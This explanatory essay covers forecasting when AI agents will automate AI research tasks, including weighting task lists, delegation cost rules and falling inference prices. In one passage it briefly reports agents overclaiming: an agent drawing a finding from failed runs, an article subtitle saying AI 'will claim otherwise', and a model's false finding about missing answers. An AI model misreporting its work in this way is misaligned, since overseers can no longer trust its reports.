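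The steepness of the curve behind METR's time horizon affects how quickly agents become reliable at tasks of a given length. Suppose the horizon grows from 4 hours to 64, which is four doublings and would take a little over 14 months at METR's latest rate. If the curve is steep, with its exponent b equal to 3, success on tasks that take humans 16 hours rises from about 2% to 98%, and a lab that found agents useless for these tasks at the start could depend on them by the end. If b is 0.25, success rises from 41% to 59%, so agents would be of some use from the start but still unreliable at the end.

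A forecaster who expects progress to come in waves should therefore give each task its own capability date and expect little warning before AI can do it. If progress is more like a tide, AI will partly help with nearly every task early on, and the date when it can do a given task will depend much more on the required standard. Requiring 90% success instead of 50% might delay that date by months if progress comes in waves, and by years if it is like a tide.

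Li and colleagues' finding need not contradict METR's, since the two groups sampled different work. METR's established tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained enough for a computer to score. Li and colleagues' tasks come from many occupations, and people who do those jobs judged the answers. AI R&D includes both kinds of work. Writing and optimising experiment code resembles METR's tasks, while planning a project or explaining its results is closer to the text-based work that Li and colleagues tested. It is therefore reasonable to assume a wave for the coding tasks on the list and a tide for the others, although neither group sampled the full range of work at a frontier lab. Under Epoch AI's threshold, a steady rise in quality can still produce a sudden rise in the number of tasks that a lab is willing to hand over.

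### How the weights change the answer

The table describes a hypothetical project with five tasks, run by a small team at a frontier lab. All the numbers are invented, but the ratings, which use Epoch AI's scale, roughly follow the evidence above. The last column shows how many working days a month the rest of the project has to wait for each task.

| Task | Rating | Hours a week per researcher | Days a month the project waits |
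|---|---|---|---|
| Write code for experiments | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Monitor runs | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Analyse results | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Choose the next experiment | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Decide whether to scale up a result | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 40 | 20 |

A task counts as automatable if its rating is 4 or 5, which means a person at most supervises. The tasks AI can do account for 24 of the 40 hours of work (60%) but only 5 of the 20 days of waiting time (25%). Choosing the next experiment takes each researcher only half a day a week, but a wrong choice can waste a week of chip time, so no one decides until the most experienced people have looked at the results.

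Hours are the better weight for estimating how much paid labour AI could replace, but waiting time is closer to what matters for research acceleration. If AI did its two tasks instantly and nothing else changed, weighting by hours would imply that the project could run 2.5 times as fast, since 1/(1 − 0.6) is 2.5. Weighting by waiting time would imply 1.33 times. A forecaster who concludes that research will soon go more than twice as fast because AI can do 60% of it has used the wrong weights. Waiting time is itself a simplification, because a team can often work on something else while it waits, and economists' formal models of bottlenecks allow for this.

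Giving partial credit narrows the gap. The average rating is 3.3 out of 5 (66%) when tasks are weighted by hours and 2.4 (48%) when they are weighted by waiting time. But averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, even though the person still does much of the work until the rating reaches 4. Listing the tasks that have passed a stated threshold is usually more informative than quoting an average.

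The ratings are also subjective, and Epoch AI admits that its own are quite so. Suppose one rater lowers the score for monitoring from 4 to 3, because somebody still has to decide what to do about the hardest faults. The automatable share by hours falls from 60% to 40%. Another rater keeps the original score for monitoring but has seen an agent analyse results well, and raises that task from 3 to 4. The share rises from 60% to 80%, twice the first rater's figure.

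Some of this disagreement comes from differences in what the raters know. No rater could have had first-hand experience of all the occupations that Eloundou and colleagues covered. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about their own jobs. Experience with AI also matters, because a researcher who runs several agents all day may get a good result from a model that fails for an occasional user. For AI R&D, the best raters would be people at the labs, who know both the work and the tools but may have a stake in the answer. Several raters should agree on what counts as a pass and then score the tasks separately, and the forecaster should use the full range of their scores in the final estimate. Internal records, such as OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeed at different kinds of task, can be used to check the scores.

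### Tasks that change once AI does them

A task list describes a job as people do it now, but using AI changes the job. Suppose agents take over coding and monitoring in the example, and each researcher spends 4 hours a week checking the agents' work instead of 24 hours doing it themselves. A round of research that used to take a week now takes 20 hours of the researcher's time. If there are enough chips to run twice as many experiments, the researcher can fit in two rounds a week: 8 hours of checking, 16 of analysing results, 8 of choosing experiments and 8 of deciding what to scale up.

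A new task list based on this timetable would include no hours for writing code or monitoring runs, and every remaining task would be either new or rated 3 or less. The automatable share would seem to have fallen from 60% to roughly zero just as the team doubled its output with AI. Keeping the original weights avoids this, much as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods. The fixed list gives a consistent trend, but it gradually stops matching the work people actually do.

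Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran into the same difficulty when trying to forecast the automation of a single job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Ho gave AI three tasks from work there, and it failed at all of them. Ho then estimated when AI would have an even chance of succeeding at each task on the first try: late 2027 for rebuilding a complex interactive website, mid-2028 for transferring a finished article to two publishing systems, and around the end of 2028 for writing an article, with two rounds of comments allowed. Ho found writing easier than building the website but expected AI to master it later, so how hard tasks are for people is a poor guide to the order in which AI will learn to do them.

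Ho did not expect to be out of work by 2029, because the job would shift to the tasks AI still did badly. For instance, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than the staff did, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho argues that forecasts tend to be too early when they reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will be able to do it.

Waiting for AI to pass every item on a task list could instead give a date that is too late. Some tasks exist only because people do the research. A team writes memos so that colleagues know what it has found, but agents might share their results in some other way, so a lab could automate its research without any AI learning to write a good memo. Epoch AI also warns that future systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like present research, and a list of human tasks would then miss most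 of the work.

Using agents also creates tasks that weren't on the original list. For example, someone has to notice that 22% of the runs in a pilot experiment failed because of the token limit, and reject the finding that the agent drew from them. The subtitle of Owen and Bye's article on whether AI can automate AI R&D is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". People also have to divide work among agents, give them access to data, and decide which results deserve attention. A forecaster should add these tasks as they appear and rate them like any others, since AI may also learn to do the checking. Until it does, checking can become the slowest part of the project. If each experiment takes a person an hour to review and agents increase the number of experiments from 4 to 40 a week, weekly review time rises from 4 hours to 40.

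## Working out whether it pays to give a task to AI

To estimate a cost-parity date, a forecaster has to compare the cost of running an agent and checking its work with the cost of the labour it saves. Economists have made this comparison in most detail for computer vision (AI that interprets images), and their method applies to AI research much better than their results do.

### Why most firms would not automate visual tasks

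In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated which visual tasks US firms would save money by automating. They searched O\*NET by hand and found 414 tasks that computer vision might do, such as checking products for defects. They then asked people familiar with each job how accurate a system would have to be. One of their benchmarks was the error rate at which a worker would be fired.

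Svanberg and colleagues next estimated the cost of a system that accurate over a five-year life. They assumed that a firm would start from an existing vision model and train it further on its own images. Engineering would cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance, and data and computing would cost extra. Greater accuracy costs much more because, in their formula, halving the error rate takes more than 300 times as much training data. They compared the total with the pay of everyone at the firm who does the task, multiplied by the share of their work that the task makes up. Because the system is as accurate as the workers, they assumed that the two are equally useful and that the firm picks the cheaper one.

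The paper's example is a small bakery. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a camera that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. Over five years, those savings are worth about $65,000 at the paper's discount rate of 5%. The engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million, or 44 times as much. A bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to cover that cost, and this number is the "minimum viable scale" for the task.

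Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would save firms money on only 23% of visual work, measured by workers' pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

The 23% figure is not very sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to 30% if the system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker, and to 49% if data and computing are free and a small engineering team is enough. The amount worth spending on a system ranges from less than $1,000 for some tasks to at least $100 million for others, so each further halving of the price adds only a modest number of tasks.

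For the same reason, falling costs take a long time to have their full effect. If system costs halved every year, half of visual work would be worth automating by 2026, but some would still be cheaper to leave with people in 2042. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating even by 2042. Thompson, one of the paper's authors, said in MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024) that the process would take decades even if costs fell by 20% a year. The bakery would have to wait between five and six years if costs halved every year, and about 36 years if they fell by 10% a year.

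Parts of the estimate rest on weak evidence. The engineering costs come from a single case study of a system that predicted time series, not one that analysed images. About 40% of the tasks need an accuracy above 95%, a range for which Svanberg and colleagues had no cost data and had to extrapolate. However, when they varied these and other cost assumptions one at a time, the share never rose above 33%.

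### When it pays to automate only part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems good enough to replace a worker on the whole task. Four of the five authors later helped to write a paper that drops this restriction. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how good a system to build, with people doing whatever the system can't. In simplified notation, the firm's cost is

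C = (1 − d × m) × W + K(m)

Here W is the cost of having people do the whole task, d is the share of the task that is visual, m is the share of that visual part that AI takes over, and K(m) is the cost of building and running a system that can take over that much. The firm chooses the m that minimizes C. Because K rises more and more steeply as the system approaches human accuracy, the cheapest m is often below 1.

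Suppose a firm pays people $1 million a year to do an entirely visual task, and that an AI system would have no running costs. A $200,000 system would take over 80% of the work and save $800,000. Spending another $100,000 to reach 95% would save a further $150,000, which is also worthwhile. But if automating the last 5% would cost another $400,000 and save only $50,000, the firm should leave that part to people. If ten such firms shared the system, automating the last 5% would save them $500,000 in total, so full automation would pay.

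Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues link accuracy to labour saved by treating a visual task as narrowing down possibilities. A radiologist choosing between 256 equally likely diagnoses needs the equivalent of eight yes-or-no questions. If AI cuts the list to eight diagnoses, three questions remain, and they assume that the radiologist's time falls by five eighths. Psychologists have found that people do take longer to choose when there is more uncertainty. The assumption is much less safe for research, where someone checking an agent's conclusion may have to work through the whole argument again.

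The paper finds that when each firm builds its own system, the cheapest choice is to automate 10.8% of visual work, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. The 10.8% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because it counts only the visual part of each task and allows for partial automation. When a single system serves the whole economy, the total rises to 99.6%, including 95.8 points from full automation.

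Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where few users share the cost of a system. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many users share the cost of a lab's agents before applying these findings to that lab.

### Why a general agent changes the comparison

A frontier lab's researchers use the same model to write experiment code that its customers use for many other kinds of work, so the cost of developing the model is spread across many tasks. That cost is also irrelevant when a researcher decides whether to give an agent an afternoon's debugging, because the lab has already spent the money and can't get it back by having the researcher do the work by hand.

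The closest match in the vision research is therefore the case in which a single system could do each task across the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues found that 88% of visual work would then be worth automating. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a follow-up by some of the same authors, stresses that such a system would be hard to achieve because general models still need costly customisation for each use. Svanberg and colleagues also expected progress in general models to slow, but acknowledged that language models adapt to new settings more easily than vision models do. The rapid growth in time horizons since then makes the 23% a poor guide to what a frontier lab would automate.

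The lab still has some customisation costs, because somebody has to set up the agents' access to its code, data and chips. But it can spread these costs over thousands of tasks, while the small bakery can spread its costs over only one task, done by five bakers.

Running costs matter far more for agents than for vision systems. Svanberg and colleagues could almost ignore them because a chip that rented for $0.34 an hour could classify about 50 million images per hour. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. A forecaster should therefore focus more on whether each attempt is worth making than on whether a lab can afford to build the system.

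### A rule for delegating one task

Suppose a researcher can either do a task or let an agent try it first. If the agent goes first, the lab pays for the attempt and the review whatever happens, and the researcher does the task only if the attempt fails. Let a be the cost of the attempt, r the cost of reviewing it, p the chance that it succeeds, and H the cost of having a person do the task. Assume for now that the reviewer always recognises a failure. The expected cost of trying the agent first is

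a + r + (1 − p) × H

Giving the task straight to the researcher costs H. Trying the agent first is therefore cheaper when

a + r < p × H

The right-hand side is the labour an attempt saves on average, so it is the most the lab should pay for the attempt and its review combined.

For example, suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, at a cost to the lab of $300 an hour, so H is $900. The agent uses $60 of inference, and the review takes half an hour and costs $150, for a total of $210. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the limit is $414, and delegation saves an average of $204 per task. If it succeeds 23% of the time, the limit is $207, and delegation loses an average of $3 per task. The costs are invented, but both success rates come from OpenAI's estimates for its own agents.

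The break-even success rate is 210/900, or about 23.3%. The table shows how small changes would make the weaker agent worth using.

| Case | Attempt and review | Average labour saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% success | $210 | $414 | $204 |
| 23% success | $210 | $207 | −$3 |
| 23% success, free inference | $150 | $207 | $57 |
| 23% success, review takes 15 minutes | $135 | $207 | $72 |
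| 23% success, failed attempts save the researcher a tenth of the work | $210 | $276 | $66 |

Halving the review time helps more than making inference free. With half an hour of review, even an agent that costs nothing to run has to succeed at least one time in six for delegation to be worthwhile. A forecaster who expects falling prices alone to make delegation worthwhile should check how much of the cost is review, because cheaper tokens don't reduce review costs unless AI also does the reviewing.

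The last row of the table is a form of partial automation. A failed attempt may still produce a useful test or rule out one cause of a bug. It can also mislead the researcher, in which case the average saving is lower than p × H.

The review cost, r, should include all the time people spend on the attempt. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI output with the energy used to produce it, uses records of experts working with AI. The records include time spent setting up the task, writing prompts, monitoring, correcting the output and waiting for it. If the researcher in the example also needs 20 minutes to explain the task to the agent, r rises from $150 to $250 and the break-even success rate rises from 23% to 34%.

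### The rule applied to professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applied the same formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. On average, an expert took nearly seven hours to do a task, at a cost of $361, and assessing a model's attempt took nearly two hours and cost $86. GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar on average, or 1/474 as much as the expert's work, but experts preferred its work to a professional's only 39% of the time. Once the costs of reviewing every attempt and redoing the rejected ones were included, trying GPT-5 first was only about 15% cheaper than using the expert alone. Experts preferred the work of an older model, GPT-4o, 12.5% of the time, and trying it first raised the total cost by about 11%.

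These models are now well over a year old, but the result shows that comparing only token prices with wages can be misleading. Review cost 24% as much as doing the task, so even a free model would have had to win about 24% of the time to break even.

The analysis is harsh on AI in two respects. It counts an attempt as a failure whenever the expert's version was better, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but worse than the expert's. An employer content with acceptable work would have a higher p. The analysis also charges for reviewing the model's work but not for reviewing the expert's. Research teams check one another's code as well, and if that costs c per task, the rule becomes

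a + r < p × (H + c)

In the earlier example, a c of just $60 raises the limit at 23% success from $207 to about $221, and delegation pays.

In another respect, the analysis makes AI look better than it is. GDPval's instructions contain everything needed for the task, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context. Researchers often leave out a lot when they ask a colleague to do something, so a success rate from such a benchmark is probably too high for everyday lab work.

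### When to try again

If the first attempt fails, the lab can pay for another. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for this too. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success and the lab keeps trying until one works, the expected cost is

(a + r) / p

For the three-hour task, that is about $457 at 46% success, compared with $696 when the researcher takes over after one failure. At 23% success, it is about $913, which is more than the researcher costs. If the first attempt is worth making, every later one is too, because the lab faces the same choice each time.

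In practice, METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that a failure is evidence that the agent can't do the task. In the extreme case, where an agent always succeeds at 46% of tasks and always fails at the others, a second attempt at a failed task has no chance of working and wastes $210. Forecasters should therefore estimate the success rate of second attempts separately. A researcher may improve the agent's chances by explaining what went wrong, but writing the explanation also takes time.

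Retrying is most attractive when a computer can check the result. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, with no charge for review. By that measure, the agent that succeeds 23% of the time costs about $261 per success, compared with $900 for the researcher. Using the same agent can therefore save money when the task is to make code run faster, which a timer can check, but waste money when the task is to interpret an ambiguous experiment.

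A model with a higher price per token can cost less per success and reduce the total cost of a task. Erol and colleagues estimated the average cost of solving problems from a difficult mathematics competition, using either a model or a human expert for each problem, whichever was cheaper. The average was $14.01 with GPT-4o available and $2.85 with o1, which charged more per token but solved more of the problems. A lab should therefore choose the model that makes p × H − a − r largest.

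### Mistakes that get past the reviewer

The calculation so far counts only the wasted attempt as the cost of a failure. In research, a mistake that nobody notices can cost far more. If the reviewer in Epoch AI's test had believed GPT-6 Astra's false finding about the missing answers, researchers might have based their next experiments on it.

To allow for this, let p be the chance that the reviewer accepts the work, f the chance that the work is accepted but wrong, and L the average loss when that happens, including the cost of redoing the task. Delegation now pays when

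a + r + f × L < p × H

In the example, delegation saved an average of $204 per attempt at an acceptance rate of 46%. If 2% of all attempts are wrong but accepted, delegation stops paying once the average loss from each of these errors exceeds $10,200. A mistake in a chart for an internal meeting will rarely cost that much, but one in the code for a large training run easily could. The lab might therefore give the chart to an agent and the training code to an engineer, even if the agent is equally good at both.

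Researchers make mistakes too, so only the agent's extra mistakes count against it. In the example, 2 of every 46 accepted attempts are wrong, or about 4.3%. If the researcher makes serious mistakes equally often and they cost as much, the risk of mistakes is no reason to prefer the researcher. The comparison should also include how serious the mistakes are, since an agent might make fewer but worse ones. Patwardhan and colleagues left losses from such mistakes out of their savings estimates, although graders judged that roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic if anyone had used the work.

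The lab can also spend more on review. If another 20 minutes of a researcher's time, costing $100, would cut the rate of missed mistakes from 2% to 1%, the extra review is worth paying for whenever the average loss from a missed mistake is more than $10,000.

At the other extreme, the lab can stop reviewing and fully automate the task. Every failure then gets through and costs L, whereas a perfect reviewer would have caught it and handed the task to a researcher for H. Review is worth its cost when

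r < (1 − p) × (L − H)

If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, half an hour of review saves money when a failure costs more than about $1,180. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the threshold is $15,900. Supervised work can therefore reach cost parity long before dropping the supervision saves money.

### When a result is worth more than the wage

The rule can also allow for urgency, as when a training run has stalled. Suppose each hour of delay costs the lab D. A person would deliver the result in T hours, while the agent's attempt and its review take t hours. If the person starts only after the agent has failed, the rule becomes

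a + r + D × t < p × (H + D × T)

Let D be $500 an hour, T three hours and t one hour. The left-hand side is then $710. At 46% success the right-hand side is $1,104, and the advantage of trying the agent first grows from $204 to $394. At 23% the right-hand side is $552, which is $158 less than the left. Urgency makes the weaker agent a worse choice because most of its attempts fail, and each failure delays the person by an hour.

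Often, though, the right person isn't free. If the only engineer who could do the job is busy until tomorrow and would deliver the result in 20 hours, but a colleague can review the agent's work now, the right-hand side at 23% rises to about $2,500, so the lab should try the agent even though it usually fails. Forecasts that compare the agent's time with the person's working time leave out this benefit, because much of the delay in an organisation is waiting for somebody to become available.

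A researcher's time can also be worth more to a lab than the salary, because frontier labs compete for a small number of experienced researchers and can't hire more of them at the current wage. If an hour is worth $900 to the lab rather than $300, the three-hour task costs $2,700 and the half-hour review costs $450. With inference still at $60, the weaker agent is now worth using, because the attempt and review cost $510 against a limit of $621. When researchers are scarce, inference becomes cheaper relative to doing the task by hand, but review doesn't, because the reviewer's time is just as scarce.

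Some tasks would not get done without the agent. For these, the lab should replace H with V, the value of the result. A speculative experiment worth $600 would not justify $900 of a researcher's time, but an agent that costs $210 and has a 46% chance of success has an expected return of $276. A lab can therefore use agents heavily without replacing any of the work its researchers were already doing. This use adds to research output, but a forecaster who counted it as saved labour would overstate how much of the researchers' existing work AI had taken over.

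### Spending more on agents than on the researcher

A lab may reasonably spend more on agents than on the person who directs them. At the assumed $300 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $2,400. By mid-August, users at the 90th percentile of OpenAI's research organisation were using more than $7,000 of tokens a day at API prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top users' figure at up to $23,000 a day.

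Suppose agents attempt 16 tasks that would each take a person a full day, and a researcher spends the whole day reviewing their work, at half an hour per attempt. Each attempt costs $440 in inference, so the agents cost $7,040, nearly three times the researcher's $2,400. If 46% of the attempts succeed, the lab pays $9,440, including the researcher's time, for work that would have taken people more than seven days and cost about $17,700. Limiting the agents' budget to the researcher's salary for the day would cut the number of attempts from 16 to five and lose most of the gain.

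The result depends heavily on review time. If each attempt takes two hours to check, the researcher can review only four a day, and the gain falls from about $8,200 to about $260. The result also depends on finding enough suitable tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users at OpenAI are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly. A researcher with only five good tasks to delegate would gain little from paying for 16 attempts.

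Spending, like agent runtime, is only an input. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures usage by what it would have cost at API prices. Because researchers there have no usage limit, some may be running attempts that cost more than they save. Researchers will also tend to delegate the most promising tasks first, so the average attempt can save more than it costs even if the last one loses money. To judge whether a lab would gain from using more AI, a forecaster needs the success rate, review time and value of the next task the lab would delegate.

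## Projecting how fast the cost of AI work falls

An agent that is too expensive for a task this year may be worth using next year, so a forecaster needs to know how fast the cost of that task is falling. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen very fast, but running the newest models on the hardest tasks has become more expensive, because the best models tend to be larger and to write more tokens before they answer.

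Suppose an agent fixes a certain kind of bug for $10, and a year later a new agent fixes it for $1. The lab then gives the new agent a harder bug, which takes 100 times as many tokens and costs $100. Last year's task now costs a tenth as much, while the hardest task AI can do costs ten times as much. The rising price affects how expensive a task is on its capability date, and the falling price determines how long the lab then has to wait for cost parity.

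### How fast the price of a fixed score has fallen

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. A summary of the work, Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), gives annual declines of 7-fold to 10-fold for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics.

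The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. In their most striking example, an OpenAI model in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. Because this drop of roughly 80-fold a year comes from the early period, a forecaster who took it as typical would greatly overestimate how fast prices fall.

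Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found slower declines, of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, and then fitted the equation

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

Here t is the date in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient b₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−b₂) a year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a buyer who cares about cost would choose among those.

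They also looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to serve these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach a given score.

| Benchmark | All models | 90% interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
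| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | No estimate | No estimate |

The last column shows the open-weight figures divided by the improvement in hardware, whose cost for a given performance fell by about 30% a year. The result, about threefold a year, is the estimated contribution of better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data and more efficient model designs.

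Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Part of the progress on GPQA Diamond therefore came from spending more. With the cost of the test held constant, scores improved only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller for software and mathematics, which is somewhat reassuring for forecasters of AI R&D.

### Why the estimates differ

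Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold decline and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold are closer than they look. Gundlach and colleagues' interval for competition mathematics easily includes 13, and their interval for science nearly reaches it. The two groups used different mixes of benchmarks, and prices fall faster in mathematics than in most other subjects. Gundlach and colleagues' price data also end in November 2025, while Epoch AI's include models from 2026. The decline may have sped up since then. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post that CatalystNeuro published in August 2026, puts it at about thirtyfold in a year.

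The price of a given performance level also falls faster when models have only recently reached it. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A sample with many newly reached scores will therefore show a faster decline than one with many older scores.

Much higher figures usually come from measuring the price per token instead of the price of a completed task. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token for a given performance was falling by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but warned that the fastest declines might not last. The price per token doesn't account for the extra tokens that newer models write. If it halves but the same task takes twice as many tokens, the task costs the same as before.

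*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) argues that this has happened across the whole market. In the September 2026 version, the quality-adjusted price per token roughly halves each year (a fall of 0.73 log points), but the price per completed task has stopped falling. This seems hard to reconcile with the other studies, which also count the tokens each benchmark needs. Some of the difference is probably because Zhu uses more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers, including poor bargains, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest option. Gundlach and colleagues also found slower declines when they included every model in their data. A lab that switches to the best-value model whenever one appears should expect its costs to fall faster than the market average.

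Average spending per token can overstate how fast the cost of AI work falls. Fortune (2026) reports, using figures from the payments company Ramp, that US businesses paid 41% less per million tokens in September 2026 than at the peak in March. But frontier models' share of use was also falling, so part of the drop came from businesses buying weaker models.

### Do agents cost more as tasks get longer?

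All these studies use benchmarks made up mostly of short questions. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether agents are getting more expensive as their time horizons grow. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If horizons triple and the cost of a horizon-length task also triples, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive even as they become more capable.

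Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart that shows how each agent's horizon grows with spending per task, up to a point where more spending achieves little. Human engineers cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but some cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that real-world use of agents would increasingly lag METR's trend, though he called the evidence moderate because it covered few models and OpenAI's prices on the chart may have been too high.

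The method can also overstate the hourly cost, because the spending on the chart is a cap on each task, not what a typical success costs. With a cap of $240, an agent might solve most two-hour tasks for $10 and need the full amount only for a few much longer ones. Dividing the cap by two hours would give $120 an hour, even though most two-hour tasks cost only $5 an hour.

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain objected that every model Ord considered was among the best available when it came out. Ord's comparison therefore leaves out the later fall in costs as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips. For example, scoring about 27% on the benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were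 more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Ord and Denain can both be right, because Ord is arguing about the price on the capability date and Denain about how quickly that price falls. The 2026 data support Ord on the cost of the best performance. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks but cost $838 per solved task, enough to pay a person $100 an hour for a full working day.

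A slightly weaker model often costs far less. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares agents on long AI R&D tasks. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 a task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. In the part of *PhysDesignBench* (2026) where agents reimplement engineering designs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 for $32.98 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 for $4.59. In both tests, giving up less than 5% of the score saved more than 80% of the inference cost. These comparisons don't measure how prices change over time, and the lost points could come from the tasks that a lab cares about most. Still, they suggest that the highest price on the market is a poor guide to what most of the work has to cost.

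It is less clear whether the hourly cost of the best agents is rising. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies that horizons grow about tenfold a year, so the cost of a horizon-length task could also grow tenfold without raising the hourly cost. Gundlach and colleagues' range for rising frontier costs, 3-fold to 18-fold, includes tenfold, so it is consistent with either falling or rising hourly costs. The range also comes from an earlier period and from tests that don't get longer.

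For research tasks that agents can already do, Denain's argument is stronger. Even the $89.90 average is less than an hour's pay at $100 an hour, and the tasks are meant to be long. Ord's warning matters more for tasks at the edge of what agents can do, where a lab may need the most expensive model and many attempts.

### From the capability date to the cost-parity date

Let M be how many times too expensive AI is on the capability date, and let d be how many times cheaper the same work becomes each year. After t years, AI is M/dᵗ times as expensive as it needs to be. It reaches cost parity when this ratio is 1, so dᵗ = M. Taking logarithms gives

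t = ln(M) / ln(d)

If M is 1 or less, there is no delay, and the cost-parity date is the same as the capability date.

M should be the cost of an attempt divided by the most that the lab can afford to pay for it under the delegation rule, p × H − r (the average labour saved minus the cost of review). Suppose a task would take a researcher 30 hours at $300 an hour, so H is $9,000. If the agent succeeds half the time and review costs $1,500, the lab can afford $3,000 for an attempt. If an attempt costs $30,000, M is 10, and at a fivefold yearly fall in cost the forecast delay is 17 months. Dividing $30,000 by the researcher's $9,000 instead would give an M of only 3.3 and a delay of 9 months.

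The table gives the delay in years for two values of M.

| How many times too expensive (M) | 13-fold yearly fall | 5-fold yearly fall | 3-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The delay depends on the logarithm of M, so even a large error in the starting cost has a limited effect. If the true cost is twice the estimate, the delay grows by about three months if costs fall 13-fold a year, five months at 5-fold and eight months at 3-fold. An error in d can matter more. At the 1.7-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest scores, a task that starts ten times too expensive would take more than four years to reach parity.

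The formula also assumes that prices fall at a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye found that they fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, a task that is ten times too expensive reaches parity in about 7 months, and one that is a hundred times too expensive in about 16. At a constant 13-fold a year, they would take 11 and 22 months.

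In the same terms, Ord's concern is that if hourly costs at the frontier keep rising, each new task will start with a higher M than the one before. Suppose the starting M triples each year while the price of any given task falls fivefold a year. Two tasks that become possible a year apart will then become affordable about 1.7 years apart, and the gap between capability and cost parity will keep growing. If the starting M stays constant, so does the gap, and if it stays below 1, there is no gap.

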